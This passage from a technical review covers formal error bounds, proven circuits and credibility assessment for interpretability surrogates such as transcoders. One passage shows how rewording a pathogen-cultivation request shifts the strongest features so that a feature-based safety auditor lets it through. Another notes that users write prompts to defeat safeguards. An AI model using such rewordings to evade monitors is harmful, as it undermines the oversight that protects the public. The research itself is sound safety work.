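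*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) used this idea to check whether compressed copies of simple feed-forward networks matched the originals for every input in a region. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) improves on those bounds but notes that such methods have mostly worked on tiny input regions. It proposes requiring two classifiers to agree only where one of them is confident, which should make larger regions feasible.

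*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) extended formal comparison to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models. Its regions contain rewordings of a sentence. If each of ten words has four synonyms, the sentence has almost 10 million versions, too many to check one by one for every sentence. Ladner and Althoff instead take, for each word, the convex hull of the vectors that represent the word and its synonyms. The region contains every combination of points from these hulls.

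For a given layer, a verification tool checks whether the surrogate's error can exceed some value $\delta$ anywhere in the region. Repeating the check with different values gives the smallest $\delta$ the tool can prove as an upper bound. A search for inputs with large errors gives a lower bound, so the true maximum error lies between the largest error found and the smallest bound proved.

For the autoencoder in layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven bound on the error in each activation was typically below 1. Rewording the sentence can change the network's own activations by about as much. GPT-2 has 768 activations per token, so an error of 1 in each would give an error vector of length about 28. Both the proven bounds and the errors found by searching were larger in later layers, so a weak verification tool is not the only cause of the growth. The bounds were generally larger for transcoders, which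 imitate a calculation instead of reproducing their input.

Training can lower the proven error bound. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer-6 autoencoder to make its error easier to bound, the proven bound fell by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell by 81%, to 13.9.

These results apply to one layer at a time. Current tools can't track the whole region through a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region at each layer from activations they had computed. An untested combination of synonyms could produce activations outside these regions. To bound the error of a complete replacement model, they would have to connect the layers, and the errors could then multiply, as in the 12-layer example.

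### Circuits with guarantees

Some researchers explain a network by finding a circuit, a small subset of its components that produces a particular behaviour. They fix the other components at constant values, a step called patching, and check, usually on a sample of inputs, whether the output stays nearly the same.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use proofs instead of sampled inputs to bound a circuit's error. They join the network and a copy of the circuit at a shared input, then use a verification tool to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a tolerance throughout a small region around each chosen image. Their algorithm starts with the whole network, tries removing each component, and leaves it out if the proof still succeeds.

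They compared the proven circuits, which by construction stay within the tolerance throughout the region, with circuits found by sampling. The table gives the share of sampled circuits that also stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Images | Components in the network | Sampled circuits that held up | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
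| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components on CIFAR-10 compared with 16. The main obstacle is scale. The largest network had 72 components, each a neuron or an image filter, while a language-model surrogate may have millions of features.

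The constants used for patching also affect the result. When Hadad and colleagues let the patched components take any value they could reach over a region of inputs, only 33% to 63% of circuits found with the usual constants stayed within the tolerance. They can also prove this kind of robustness, but the proof took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

Even a proven circuit may contain unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The network returns 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and 0 otherwise:

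| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 1 if the bits differ | 1 if the bits differ | always 0 |

The network's output always equals $x_2$, because components 2 and 3 cancel, and so do 4 and 5. The circuit made of components 1, 2 and 3 also returns $x_2$. Removing any one of them breaks it, so an algorithm that tries removing one component at a time would stop there, although component 1 is enough on its own. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, checking the circuit against a range of inputs and patched values together prevents this.

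### Proofs built from explanations

Gross and colleagues used explanations to prove that a network performs well on all its possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could test every one, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%. They then looked for shorter proofs, which use knowledge of how the network works to avoid checking each input.

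The networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most attention. Part of the calculation doesn't fit this explanation, and the proof assumes that part takes the values that harm accuracy most. An incomplete explanation therefore lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
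| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into separate paths and check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention pattern to group cases | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path calculations | 28.3% | 2 million |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain sequences with few different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. This reduces the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The later proofs lower it much more, mainly because errors in separate parts of the calculation might all combine in the worst way.

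These guarantees concern the network's accuracy rather than the surrogate's error, but the gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy helps measure how much the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when the simplified attention calculation was closer to the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Simplicity matters too, because running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee without explaining anything.

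Later work extends the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of four or five objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible inputs, few enough to check directly. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed the MLP in one-layer transformers that add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. They found that each neuron in effect computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. This matters for transcoders, which replace MLPs, because the networks Gross and colleagues had studied contained none.

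In all these tasks, a researcher can list every input and knows the right answer to each, but neither is true of ordinary conversation. A developer would have to state precisely what counts as a correct or safe answer before anyone could prove a lower bound on how often the network gives one.

### Tracing an error to its layers

The adjoint method described earlier uses the sensitivity of one chosen output instead of a worst case over all directions. Hintermüller, Hinze and Korolev (2026), in *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs*, apply it to the depth of a network. They treat the layers as time steps in a differential equation and estimate how much each step contributes to the error in the training objective, so that they can add layers where the contributions are largest. They tested the method on classification tasks. In practice they omit the formula's remainder, so the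 result is an estimate.

Researchers could adapt the idea to replacement models. Let $Q$ be the quantity of interest, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens. If $\delta_\ell$ is the amount by which the MLP output in layer $\ell$ differs from the transcoder's prediction, and $g_\ell$ is the gradient of $Q$ with respect to that output, then

$$Q_{\text{network}} - Q_{\text{replacement}} \approx \sum_{\ell} g_\ell^{\mathsf T}\,\delta_\ell.$$

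Suppose the transcoders in three layers contribute errors of +0.50, −0.45 and +0.02. The estimated total error is only 0.07 because the two large errors nearly cancel, so the surrogate would look accurate in a test of its output. Perfecting the first transcoder alone would change the total to −0.43.

The error terms in an attribution graph already provide part of this information, but the graph holds attention fixed, while the full gradient includes how attention responds. To calculate $\delta_\ell$, researchers also have to run the network on the prompt, and they can then get the output error by subtraction. The adjoint estimate is therefore useful for finding where a known error comes from, but it can't bound the error on prompts they haven't run.

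### What a validated domain could be

The boiling models typically have six inputs, each with a unit and a permitted range, so a computer can check whether a new condition lies within those ranges. A prompt has no such short list of measurements. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts. A developer could record a prompt's length, language and topic, but the surrogate's error may depend on something else. For example, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request while leaving all three measurements almost unchanged.

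The simplest workable domain is a closed list of prompts. A researcher studying how a network names the capitals of the 50 US states can fix the wording of the question, run all 50 prompts and report the surrogate's largest error. The result is exact for those prompts, like a comparison with every point in the ACAS Xu tables, but it doesn't apply to other wordings of the question.

A region around a sentence covers more, but is hard to match to what people write. The hulls that Ladner and Althoff use contain mixtures of words that no one can type, so a proof may fail because of an impossible input. Dictionaries also list synonyms that fit only one sense of a word, so the region may include sentences with a different meaning.

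Researchers could instead define the domain by the network's activations, but the usual checks work badly in so many dimensions. The transcoders that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama-3.2-1B take 2,048 activations per token. If the activations were independent, a box spanning the range of each activation over 1,000 tokens would contain only about 2% of new tokens from the same source, because nearly every token would fall slightly outside at least one range. A box built from a million tokens would contain over 99%, though the surrogate would be no more accurate. A convex hull is stricter, and even one built from a million tokens would contain few new ones. Real activations are correlated, which changes these figures. As in engineering, there is no agreed way to choose the scales and limit for a distance check.

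When the network itself is running, a developer can avoid much of this problem by measuring the error directly. A run-time check could work like this:

1. Run the network on the user's prompt and record its activations.
2. Pass those activations through the transcoders and calculate the error in each layer.
3. Run the replacement model without error terms and compare its answer with the network's.
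4. Withhold the explanation if the answers differ or an error exceeds its limit.

This check is more direct than the range checks used in reactor codes because it measures the error itself. It takes extra computing, since the transcoders may be larger than the network. It also can't detect a misleading label, or a case where the transcoders reach the right answer by a different route than the network, so the developer still needs intervention tests on prompts similar to the user's.

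The expected domain is also harder to define for a public chatbot than for a reactor. Reactor engineers can work out which conditions normal operation and foreseeable accidents will produce, but a chatbot's users choose their own prompts, and some write them to defeat its safeguards. A developer can sample past conversations to estimate the surrogate's average error for similar users, but the sample may contain no examples of the attacks that users try later.

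### A margin for an explanation

Engineers can calculate a margin for a predicted stress by subtracting it from a limit in the same units, but an explanation such as "The network works out the state before naming its capital" has no such limit. In the six-component network, component 1 alone returns $x_2$ for every input, and so do components 2 and 4 together. Both circuits have zero output error but give different explanations, so no bound on output error can distinguish them.

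A researcher can still define a margin for some narrower claims, such as that one group of features influences an answer more than another. A cautious test is whether the lead exceeds all the influence that the graph leaves unexplained. In the Dallas graph by Birardi and Paulo, the labelled features had a replacement score of 0.53, so up to 0.47 of the influence could belong to either group. If two groups shared the 0.53, the leading one would need more than 0.50 to pass. Few explanations would pass, which suggests that the rankings in such graphs are more fragile than they look. The test also relies on the local model's assumptions, such as fixed attention.

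Another possible margin is the number of features that stay active when someone rewords the prompt. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the strongest features describe workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

They also found large changes in tests on real models. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In the worst layer, GPT-2's autoencoder kept about 8 or 9 of the 20 on average, while its transcoder kept about 16 or 17. When another model paraphrased the whole sentence, the autoencoder kept about two.

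Because these tests show only how many features can change, establishing how many must stay active requires a proof. For the layer-6 autoencoder, Ladner and Althoff could prove that two or three of the 20 would remain active. An auditor could rely on those few and treat the rest as provisional. But a change in features isn't necessarily an error in the surrogate. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-word replacements, and a stable explanation of an unstable network would be wrong. Stability also isn't enough, since a surrogate with the same features active for every prompt would be perfectly stable and explain nothing.

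A margin is easier to set for a monitor that makes a yes-or-no decision. If an auditor blocks requests when a pathogen feature exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. The developer can measure both error rates on labelled requests, which gives a margin for the blocking decision even if the explanation of why the feature was active remains uncertain.

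### A credibility file for one replacement model

We can draft a credibility file for the transcoders that Mao and colleagues used with the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to see how much of this evidence already exists. The transcoders cover all 28 layers and have 163,840 features per layer, or about 4.6 million features. The proposed use is exploratory research into how the model manages an assistant's memory. When the model receives a new fact, it has to add the fact, update or delete an old one, or leave the memory unchanged.

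The ratings below are this reference's own, and Mao and colleagues did not set out to meet these requirements.

| Entry | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Find MLP features that influence the model's choice between the four actions, using prompts from the memory system mem0 | Met |
| Quantity of interest | Change in the probability of the model's chosen token when ten features are set to zero | Met |
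| Verification | Same top token as the network in 98.7% of 150 prompts, at one position in each, but possibly with error terms included | Partly met |
| Validation | On held-out cases, the chosen features had a larger effect than random ones, by 0.259, with attention held fixed | Partly met |
| Domain | Questions from one benchmark, in a fixed format, using only cases the model handled correctly; no limits for new prompts | Partly met |
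| Bound | None for the complete replacement model | Missing |
| Margin | The effect is well above zero, but there is no minimum useful effect and no allowance for transcoder error | Partly met |
| Maturity level | Level 1 for validation and uncertainty, but possibly 0 for verification, against a target of 1 | Partly met |

Solution verification scores 0 on the maturity scale unless the researchers switched off the error terms, in which case it might reach level 2 after a peer review.

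For the margin, the 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.198 to 0.321. The estimate is about four times as far from zero as from the lower end of the interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval accounts for variation between test cases, but not for the possibility that the transcoders divide the calculation into the wrong features. A similar experiment on a small Gemma-3 model gave an effect of 0.27, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen-3.

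The most important restriction, given in the domain entry, is that Mao and colleagues traced only cases in which the model did its task correctly, so that the circuits would describe successful calculations. A developer who asks why the model deleted a user's allergy from memory is asking about a case outside that domain.

They did build a separate tool that uses the traced features to identify which stage of the memory system failed. It identified the correct stage 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the system's records. These results are direct evidence about a practical use, and they don't require a bound on the transcoders' error. The tool may be accurate enough to show a developer where to look first, although it picked the wrong stage in almost a quarter of cases.

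If the developer instead wanted to certify that the model would never delete an allergy, the context of use would change and most of the ratings would fall. The evidence would have to cover every conversation in which an allergy might come up, and the missing bound would become the main gap. For the exploratory use, a much simpler first improvement would be to repeat the 150-prompt comparison with the error terms off, add cases the model got wrong, and report the largest errors alongside the average.
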